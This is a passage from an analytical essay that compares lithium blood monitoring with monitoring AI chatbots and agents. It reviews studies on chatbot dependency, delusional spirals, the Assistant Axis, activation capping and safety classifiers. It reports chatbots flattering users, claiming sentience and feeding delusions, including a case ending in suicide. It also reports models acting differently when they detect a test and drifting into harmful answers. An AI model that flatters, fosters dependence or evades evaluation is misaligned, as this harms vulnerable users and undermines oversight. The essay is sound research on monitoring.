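They regard the 23 per cent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. To estimate how many of these cases were due to the chatbot's behaviour, they used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

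number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern. The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. Having both is the closest to how people use a companion chatbot.

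The odds ratios in the paper imply that about 25 per cent of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21 per cent of those with a relationship-avoiding one. For the combination, the figures are about 27 and 18 per cent. Most people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too.

The pattern is also an imprecise sign of dependency. Participants are sorted by the direction of each change, so someone whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone whose sadness rose by forty. Some people would also show the pattern by chance. Wanting rose in about 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in about 41 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, both would happen in 28 per cent, more than the 23 per cent observed. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence than the share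 of people who show the pattern.

Researchers have not settled whether heavy chatbot use can amount to addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue from users' own accounts that it can, and they describe three types: escapist role play, artificial companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", where the pursuit of knowledge draws users in. But researchers have not yet agreed on what AI addiction would consist of or how to measure it, and people may struggle to stop using a chatbot without meeting a clinical definition of addiction. Kirk and colleagues point out two ways their own trial results differ from addiction. Larger doses of an addictive drug usually deepen dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. People with a severe addiction also carry on despite damage to their health or livelihood,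 and Kirk and colleagues did not find this in their trial.

### A peak in the middle

Attachment was greatest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1. The same was true of how engaging participants found the chatbot, how much they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop between 0.5 and 1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

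This shape makes a simple cap risky. Lowering a toxic lithium level makes the patient safer. But if a regulator capped relationship-seeking at 0.5, a company that turned its chatbot down from 1 to comply would move all its users to the strength at which people in the trial became most attached. A provider that measured only a user's attachment would have a similar problem. A middling score could come from a chatbot on either side of the peak, so the provider would not know which way to adjust it.

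Many chatbots may already be near the peak. The median model released in 2025 was at a steering strength of about 0.28, and relationship-seeking had been rising since 2023 by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. One unit of steering strength equals about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so going from 0.28 to 0.5 would mean a rise of about half a point, which would take a little over six months at that rate. This is a rough extrapolation, and companies may have changed course. OpenAI, for example, retrained ChatGPT in October 2025 to discourage emotional reliance. But a company that tunes its chatbot by users' ratings would still have reason to move towards 0.5, since people liked that strength best.

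Lithium has a range between its effective level and its toxic one, though it may be narrow. If attachment is the harm to avoid, this chatbot has no such range, because it was most appealing at the strength that produced the most attachment. It may be more like a drug whose benefit and side effect come from the same action, where a doctor has to decide how much of the side effect is acceptable.

Other effects did rise steadily with strength. In tests of the model alone, its average sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. Participants' belief that AI systems are truly conscious also rose linearly, though only by about 5 points out of 100 between the relationship-avoiding and relationship-seeking groups. A ceiling on strength would limit both effects, so whether it is a good idea depends on which harm it is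 meant to prevent. The coldest setting in the trial also had a drawback. At a strength of −1, 15.8 per cent of participants felt worse about the chatbot after saying goodbye, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other strengths.

The trial found no toxic level in the usual sense. Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on either score. The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ), and the margins of error make an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely.

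People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group did no worse than people who had only a single session, while the policy group did a little better. People who discussed emotional matters may therefore have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed, although this again relies on comparing the two studies.

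These results cover short conversations in a general population. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night gets perhaps twenty times the trial's daily exposure, and may be lonelier or more ill than the average participant. A drug company that gave healthy volunteers small doses for a month would learn something useful about safety, but not what happens to frail patients on large doses.

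### People who came to harm

The most detailed account of such people is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

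The researchers defined 28 features and used a language model to check every message for them. On a test sample, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. The model labelled 15.5 per cent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient, and 37.5 per cent as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

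Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, in some cases about travelling faster than light. One person started by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with one of the characters. Another came to believe that an AI company was committing genocide against sentient AI systems, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The message counts in these logs don't suggest a threshold between safe and harmful use, though the logs might be expected to show one if chatbots had a toxic level. The shortest log has 125 messages and the longest has 121,415, almost a third of the total. In the eleven logs that include dates, the average ranges from about 6 to about 208 messages a day. These averages can hide an intense fortnight, and some logs cover only part of a person's use (the shortest is a single conversation).

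Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to send or prompt them. If the first explanation is right, exposure leads to more exposure, and the gap between light and heavy users will tend to widen.

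The study cannot show that the chatbots caused the delusions. The researchers chose participants because they had been harmed, and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well, so it is unclear whether this much flattery is unusual. They also had no medical records showing the participants' health before they began using chatbots.

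Buck and Maheux's 2026 survey, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, does have a comparison group. In July 2025 they asked 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 about their use of AI and gave them a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis, the loss of contact with reality that includes delusions and hallucinations. After they excluded incomplete or careless answers, 952 people remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried it, but those who had tried it used it differently than other users did.

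| Answer | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Typically spends more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (no clear difference) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Agrees that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

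An odds ratio compares the odds of an answer in two groups. In the first row, the odds are 22 to 78 in the elevated-risk group and about 10 to 90 in the low-risk group, so the odds ratio is about 2.5. In the third row, the two groups hardly differed in how long their sessions lasted, so the time limits that several governments have chosen, such as a reminder after two or three hours, would not single out the people at risk. A limit on frequency wouldn't do so reliably either, because 60 of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day were at low risk.

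Buck and Maheux asked all their questions at one time, so they cannot tell whether chatbots worsen symptoms, whether people with symptoms turn to chatbots, or whether something else, such as loneliness, leads to both. A high score on the questionnaire is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. The last row of the table is also somewhat circular, since anyone who already believes that others are plotting against them is more likely to say that AI has confirmed it.

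*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, lists some of the ways doctors have suggested a chatbot might contribute to psychosis. It might set off symptoms in someone who had none, reinforce existing early symptoms, or act as a "co-author" that helps to develop a harmful story over time. If intense use can set off psychosis in healthy people, there may be a toxic level for everyone. But if chatbots mainly reinforce existing symptoms, the safe level depends on the person, and a provider would need to know about the symptoms as well as the use.

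On present evidence, chatbots do not meet the first condition, a narrow safe range, for most people. In the trial, a month of short conversations did no measurable damage at any strength, which would be unlikely if the range were narrow. The margin may be very small for people prone to delusions, but replies that confirm a delusion are still not comparable to lithium, because nobody needs any of them. The condition is more likely to apply to warmth and emotional support, which can comfort a lonely person and also make them more dependent. The amount that helps such a person could be close to the amount that harms them, but the trial studied a general population, so it was not well suited to testing this.

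### How unevenly people are exposed

The second condition is that equal doses give unequal levels. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same strength of relationship-seeking for about the same time, so their trial shows how differently people react to similar exposure. Participants who chose to say goodbye had rated their sadness at parting at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who did not. That gap is about five times the effect of relationship-seeking, though it is partly inflated because more attached people were more likely to say goodbye. It still suggests that people differ a great deal in sensitivity, which a reading taken from the chatbot would not show.

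Another large trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, let people decide how much to use the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

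None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In an earlier analysis, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less emotional dependence. The revised paper of October 2025 no longer reports such effects, so they are a poor basis for deciding which kinds of conversation to limit.

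Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and their average use ranged from about 1 to about 28 minutes a day, according to the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who are already lonely may use a chatbot more, so this pattern does not necessarily show a toxicity curve, with harm rising as exposure rises. Lithium records have a similar problem, because doctors raise the dose in patients who are doing badly.

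To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by asking some people to use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and others for 60. Neither trial did this. Kirk and colleagues came closest by comparing a month of use with a single session, but the comparison was not randomized, and even the heavier group used the chatbot little.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive. MIT Media Lab also reports worse outcomes among people who form strong attachments in their relationships and those who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life. These are also only correlations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a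 smaller study of 183 people, examined whether a chatbot's social effects depend on how human it seems to the user. A provider usually knows none of this about a new user, whereas a doctor who prescribes lithium can at least check the patient's age, weight and kidney function.

In the companion study to the trial, Phang and colleagues analysed over 4 million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Use was similarly uneven among the UK adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Before that trial began, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people with the most exposure.

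Chatbot use varies far more than lithium clearance, which has a fourfold range. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user spent about 28 times as long with the chatbot as the lightest. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The most active of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues averaged almost twenty times that daily rate, and the least active of those with dated logs averaged about half of it. But minutes and messages measure only the nominal dose. Differences in use can justify looking at heavy users more closely, but they do not meet the second condition, which requires people to receive different exposure from the same amount of use.

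There is some evidence that users differ. Sharma and colleagues found potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions about eight times as often in conversations about relationships as in those about software. Jain and Park found that memory profiles can make a model much more sycophantic. One person can therefore get a lot of flattery in an hour with a chatbot, and another almost none. The effect of the same amount of time can also depend on the topic. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, conversations were meant to be equally long, but people who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, by 7 points out of 100 in the first week and 10 in the fourth.

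Chatbots probably meet the second condition, though less clearly than lithium does. A measured signal could add information about the content of conversations to a count of minutes. The trials varied that content between groups, but it is harder to judge how much individual users with the same habits differ. If topic explains most of those differences, a provider could apply extra safeguards to conversations about relationships and would gain little from measuring each person separately, just as a doctor would not need a blood test if a patient's weight predicted the lithium level.

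### Agents

Two people who grant an agent the same permissions can let it do very different amounts of unsupervised work. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted about 60 times as long as the median turn. The figures also show that experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users but interrupted it more often.

These figures compare turns or large groups of users, not individuals with the same permissions. The spread between such individuals would be the closest match to the spread in lithium clearance. Some of the variation must also come from the tasks, since rebuilding a large program takes longer than fixing a typo. Still, when users approve nearly all the requests they see, it is hard to tell from the permission setting how carefully they are supervising. Agents meet the second condition more convincingly than chatbots do.

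AI agents also have an advantage over lithium, because a provider can observe their autonomy directly instead of inferring it from an indirect sign. The software can record each command, how long the agent worked and whether the user stepped in. It cannot record whether the user read a command before approving it, although the time between the request and the approval would give a clue.

The safe range is harder to define, because an agent can do serious damage with a single command. Anthropic judged 0.8 per cent of sampled actions by agents built on Claude to be irreversible. If every action carried that chance independently, the probability of at least one irreversible action would be:

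1 − 0.992ⁿ

where n is the number of actions. This gives about 8 per cent for 10 actions, 55 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 500. Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending an email that the user wanted to send, and in practice they cluster in certain kinds of work. But the calculation shows why more unsupervised work means more risk, with no peak in the middle like the one for attachment. A limit on unsupervised actions would reduce the danger for anyone it affected.

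The right limit would depend on where the agent is working. An agent that edits a spare copy of a program has a very wide safe range, because the user can discard the copy. An agent with access to a company's live customer database has almost none, even if it works no more independently. Agents therefore meet the first condition only in some settings, and a provider or user can often recognise those settings from the agent's permissions before it starts. In those settings, requiring every user's agent to ask before deleting live data would do more good than measuring how independently each agent has been working.

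## Is there a signal that predicts harm?

Even if the same amount of use affects people very differently, a provider needs something to measure. The third condition for monitoring a drug is that its level predicts the effect better than its dose does. The fifth requires, in part, that a single reading reliably represent a patient's usual level. A sceptic could argue that AI systems fail both conditions.

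Lithium is a single element that laboratories measure the same way for every patient, and 0.8 mmol/L means the same this year as last year. An AI system has many behaviours that might harm people, and researchers have not agreed on which to measure. Phang and colleagues used 25 classifiers to study ChatGPT, Moore and colleagues looked for 28 features in the logs of people who had come to harm, and Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviours in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*.

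A company may replace its model several times a year, and a reading that was normal for the old version may be abnormal for the new one. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its future measurements of distress among ChatGPT users might not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so test readings may not apply to ordinary use.

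These objections rule out a single test for every harm in every AI system, but medicine has no single test for every drug either. A blood test for lithium doesn't measure phenytoin. A provider might need only one signal that predicts one kind of harm in one version of a product, and the best candidate so far is the Assistant Axis.

### The Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to predict text of every kind, which enables it to write as many different characters. Later training teaches it to answer by default as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing a reply, that tracks how close it is to this character. They found it in four steps:

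1. They told a model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked each one the same 240 questions.
2. A second language model checked the replies, and the researchers kept those that were fully in character.
3. They averaged the activations for each character, then averaged the results across all the characters.
4. They averaged the activations when the model answered the same questions as its usual self, and subtracted the characters' average.

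The difference is the Assistant Axis. To project a reply onto it, the researchers average the activations over the reply and calculate a reading, as in the earlier flattery example. A high reading means the model is close to its usual character.

Lu and colleagues did this with three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They also confirmed that changing the reading changes the behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

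They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. The readings stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and writing. In all three models, the readings fell much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience tended to lower the reading, while requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept it high.

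### How well a reading predicts harmful replies

Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations to find out whether a low reading leads to harm. In the first turn, they gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and recorded the reading. In the second, they asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 first turns.

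The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model went on to give a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The distance therefore accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers (the correlation squared). Each rate is calculated from 440 questions, so the distance would predict any single answer less well.

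This result is modest but relevant to the third condition. The reading distinguished between the conversations to some extent, which a message count could not have done because they were all the same length when the researchers took the reading.

The angel and demon roles moved the model a similar distance from its usual character, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A low reading therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character it has taken up. A high reading is more informative, because replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. An ordinary lithium level is less reassuring, since a patient can still have symptoms of poisoning.

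The experiment also measured the wrong harm for most chatbot users. Helping with ransomware endangers other people, whereas Dana, the invented user whose chatbot kept agreeing with her suspicions, needs protection from flattery. Lu and colleagues offer only individual examples of harms like hers. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, and Qwen's reading fell as the model began to encourage the belief. Such examples show that drift and harm can occur together, but not how often they do.

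### A level that does not build up

A reading on the Assistant Axis mostly reflects the user's latest message, whereas a lithium level reflects several days of doses. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply.

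In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The reading dropped, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about how things work, and the reading returned to its usual range, faster than a patient's high blood lithium level would fall after one skipped tablet. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused about half the time.

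Readings sink gradually in some conversations, probably because people's messages become more emotional as the conversation goes on. *AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that individually harmless replies can reinforce a user's beliefs as they accumulate over many turns, so it calls for tests that follow whole conversations. If that is right, the effect builds up in the conversation and the person, and a provider would need a running total to see it.

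Models' behaviour during coding may be less stable than Lu and colleagues' short conversations suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used real programming sessions, the main one 1,242 turns long. They copied the session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equally long stretch of meaningless text. Models that normally say they have no preferences often chose Python after the real session. 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like their answers were.

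The change often appeared by the first check and did not grow steadily afterwards, which is further evidence against build-up. It was also mostly harmless. Models that continued the same programming task used their tools more accurately after the real session, probably because the details of the work were in their context. In plain chat, however, the models broke formatting instructions more often and wrote longer answers. Ding and colleagues measured the style of the answers, not the Assistant Axis, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other.

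Doctors take lithium samples 12 hours after a dose so that a recent tablet does not distort the result. An AI provider could similarly help make its readings more reliable by putting a standard question to a copy of each conversation, so that the reading would depend less on what the user had just written.

### The same reading in another language

Another difficulty is that researchers usually find these directions using English text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages and compared the results using cosine similarity, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Two separate English versions scored 0.969 against each other. The Spanish axis scored 0.911 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored only 0.378.

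Two separate Swahili versions scored 0.886 against each other, so noise explains some of the gap for Swahili, but less than half. The translations were also done by machine, and no person had checked them. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes that were less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with plenty of text but a similarity of only 0.62.

Lu and colleagues had set a minimum normal reading for the model based on English. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's average reading in its ordinary state was above this minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A provider that used the English minimum for every language would treat a normal Swahili conversation as a departure from character. It could set a separate range for each language, as doctors use a lower lithium target for some older patients, but it would first have to know that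 the ranges differ.

### Capping the reading

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the model. Their method, activation capping, keeps the reading from falling below a chosen minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

h is the model's activations, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), h·v is the reading and τ is the minimum. If the reading is above τ, the last term is zero and the activations don't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of the axis to bring the reading up to τ. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1, the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum is 3.1. The reading is 2.6, which is 0.5 too low, so the formula adds 0.5 times the axis. The activations become 3.3 and 1.4, and the reading becomes 3.1.

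The researchers set the minimum so that a quarter of a large collection of sample replies fell below it. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by having the model play a character. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

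Capping still left many harmful answers. Without it, these prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent cut leaves roughly 26 to 35 per cent. Capping should also work better against this kind of attack than against others, because these prompts work by changing the model's character. None of the three models was among the most advanced or had been trained to reason at length before answering.

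A reading can also change along with a behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) examined four versions of a model that researchers had adapted using different descriptions of AI users. All four had shifted away from the assistant end of the axis, but capping the shift did not change how strongly they endorsed the worldview they had learned. A provider that monitored only the reading would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

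### Too little and too much

Capping adjusts its correction to each reading, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount of a direction every time. That amount is hard to choose. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a small Llama model towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to flattery, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the behaviour usually became more pronounced at first and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 79 and 82 for two models that had received written instructions instead.

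*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which steering multiplies the probability of each possible next word by e^(strength × rate), with a different rate for each word, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, when a model is completing the sentence "Your plan is…", steering towards flattery might have a rate of 0 for "good", 1 for "great" and 2 for "genius".

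| Strength | "good" | "great" | "genius" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% |

At 0.1 the user would notice nothing. At 1.5 the model is more flattering but still varies its words. At 5 it calls almost every plan genius, and a model with a full vocabulary might repeat a few words regardless of the question. As the value rises, "great" becomes more likely and then less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern, and their experiments on eleven real models support the analysis.

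Steering therefore has something like a therapeutic range, between a strength that does nothing and one that ruins the answer. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the peak depends on the text the model is responding to, and Bas and Novak found that the best strength differs between behaviours. Bas and Novak also expected steering to work better where the examples used to find a direction differed more strongly, but the correlation was close to zero. A provider would have to find the range by trial and error for each behaviour, and that range could still be wrong for a particular conversation.

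### Classifiers and rare events

Classifiers, which read the text of conversations, avoid some of these problems because they do not require access to a model's activations. In October 2025 OpenAI used its own tools to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

- 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent;
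- 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI reported that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. If the rates had stayed the same, the first group would contain about 630,000 people and each of the others about 1.35 million. Some people would be in more than one group.

OpenAI says these estimates are initial and that such conversations are hard to detect. Its clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies, and judging a user's state of mind from text may be harder.

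The measured rate of a signal can depend heavily on how the signal is defined. McBain and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations for *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), 0.21 per cent of the conversations concerned mental health if the definition required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem. If any mental health content counted, the figure was 4.90 per cent, or 23 times as high. Differences in definition could not produce such a gap between laboratories' measurements of a lithium level.

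Even with an agreed definition, rare events produce many false alarms. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

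Suppose a classifier for suicidal plans has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and 0.15 per cent of users have such plans, as OpenAI estimates. The table shows the results for a million users.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users with suicidal plans | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 12% | about 57% |

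Because few users are affected, a classifier that correctly clears 99 per cent of unaffected users would still be wrong in almost nine out of ten flags. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. The classifier in McBain and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent when checked against human reviewers. If it were used to detect suicidal plans, only about 3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

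With 900 million users, the classifier in the left-hand column would raise about 10 million alarms a week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 21,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. False alarms matter less if the response is mild, such as showing a crisis line number, than if the company suspends an account or contacts someone. They also matter more if the company stores them, as it might in a safety summary.

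Doctors largely avoid this problem because they measure lithium only in people who take it. In the UK records that Heald and colleagues studied, about 6 per cent of results were too high. At that prevalence, about 85 per cent of alarms would be correct for a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. A provider could get closer to that rate by testing only conversations on risky subjects, though it would miss people who never raise those subjects.

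### Checking the chatbot's replies

A second check can also reduce false alarms. Akpinar and colleagues, at Microsoft, screen every reply with a statistical model that needs little computation, then use a language model to check those that look suspicious. They look for eight risk factors in the chatbot's replies rather than signs of illness in the user's messages. In four of these, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a replacement for people, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

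In a test against human labels, 86 per cent of the flags were correct, and the system found 76 per cent of the real cases. The test set contained far more of these behaviours than ordinary conversations do, so a smaller share of flags would probably be correct in use. Examples in the study by Moore and colleagues show the value of the second check more clearly. Of the first model's flags, 66 per cent were correct, compared with 97 per cent of those that passed both checks.

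Role play made replies harder to classify, as it did when Dana's chatbot flattered a fictional king. The language model on its own labelled more than a quarter of replies from the companion chatbot Replika as claiming a physical body, but many of these were stage directions, such as a character giving someone a hug.

Tentative evidence links the risk factors to harm. The system flagged 14.9 per cent of the replies in a larger set of logs from the people Moore and colleagues studied, compared with 1.5 per cent in a sample of general conversations. However, the two sets involved different models and subjects, and the first came from people already known to have had delusions.

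After a risk factor appeared in one reply, the next reply was about four to seven times as likely as an average reply to contain it again. That looks more like a drug persisting in the body than the Assistant Axis readings do. But the average covers all the conversations, so some of the effect may come from a few conversations that were full of such replies from the start.

Akpinar and colleagues write that a single detection is not evidence of harm, and that nobody should use one to judge a particular user. They leave the question of which patterns predict how users fare to future research, and the third condition depends on that research. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used a chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, so a reading would have to predict those outcomes better than a count of minutes does. Even a precisely known level may predict some effects and not others. In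 the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the strength of relationship-seeking changed people's attachment but had no discernible effect on their emotional health.

### Deciding when to raise an alarm

For any signal, a provider has to decide which reading should trigger a response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested a simple way to do this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026). A second model scores the safety of a conversation after each step, and an alarm sounds the first time the score drops below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, the provider collects conversations that people have labelled as safe or unsafe and decides what share of the safe ones it can tolerate flagging.

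One version of the method chooses the highest threshold for which:

(false alarms + 1) ÷ (safe conversations + 1) ≤ tolerated share

With 199 safe conversations and a 5 per cent tolerance for false alarms, the provider can set the threshold so that nine of them trigger the alarm. Adding the next conversation to both counts gives 10 out of 200, or 5 per cent. The method then guarantees that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of future safe conversations will cause a false alarm. An unlucky set of examples can still produce a threshold that breaks this limit, but a stricter version of the method makes that unlikely.

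Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical reasoning and on attempts to provoke harmful replies. False alarms stayed within the limits, and the alarms came earlier than those from a more complicated method. The monitor caught nearly all the unsafe cases when a model trained for the task did the scoring, but fewer than 80 per cent when a general safety classifier did. On the mathematics problems, at a tolerance of 30 per cent, the signal that needs the least computation, the model's own confidence in its words, caught about half of the wrong answers, while a specialised model caught more than 90 per cent.

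Limits like these are too loose for rare crises. At a prevalence of 0.15 per cent, if a monitor caught 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Tolerating false alarms in only 0.1 per cent of safe cases would require at least 999 safe examples, none of which could set off the alarm. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can find enough examples, but the threshold might then be so low that the monitor misses most real cases.

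The guarantee covers the average conversation and not each group of users, so false alarms could stay below 5 per cent overall while being much more common among Swahili speakers. It also assumes that future conversations resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer holds once an update changes how the model writes. The sceptic is therefore partly right about reliability. A provider can get a dependable reading for one version of a model, but it would have to label new conversations and set the threshold again after every significant update. A doctor, by contrast, can compare a patient's lithium result with one from ten years ago.

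## Does adjusting to a measured level improve results?

A reliable reading is useful only if people do better when someone acts on it. Researchers have tested this for several drugs in trials that randomly assigned which patients had their doses adjusted to a measured level. Monitoring helped considerably in one trial but made no clear difference in most of the others, even when it brought more patients into the target range.

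### High and low lithium levels

For lithium, the main evidence is a trial that Gelenberg and colleagues published in 1989. It met five of the six criteria that Nolen and colleagues set for their 2019 review, more than any other trial. Gelenberg's team randomly assigned 94 patients with bipolar disorder, all stable for at least two months, to a target level of either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.80 to 1.00 mmol/L. The median levels they reached were 0.54 and 0.83, according to *Lithium and its effects* (Manchia, Paribello and colleagues, 2024). Patients in the higher group had a significantly lower risk of relapse and coped better in daily life, but had more side effects.

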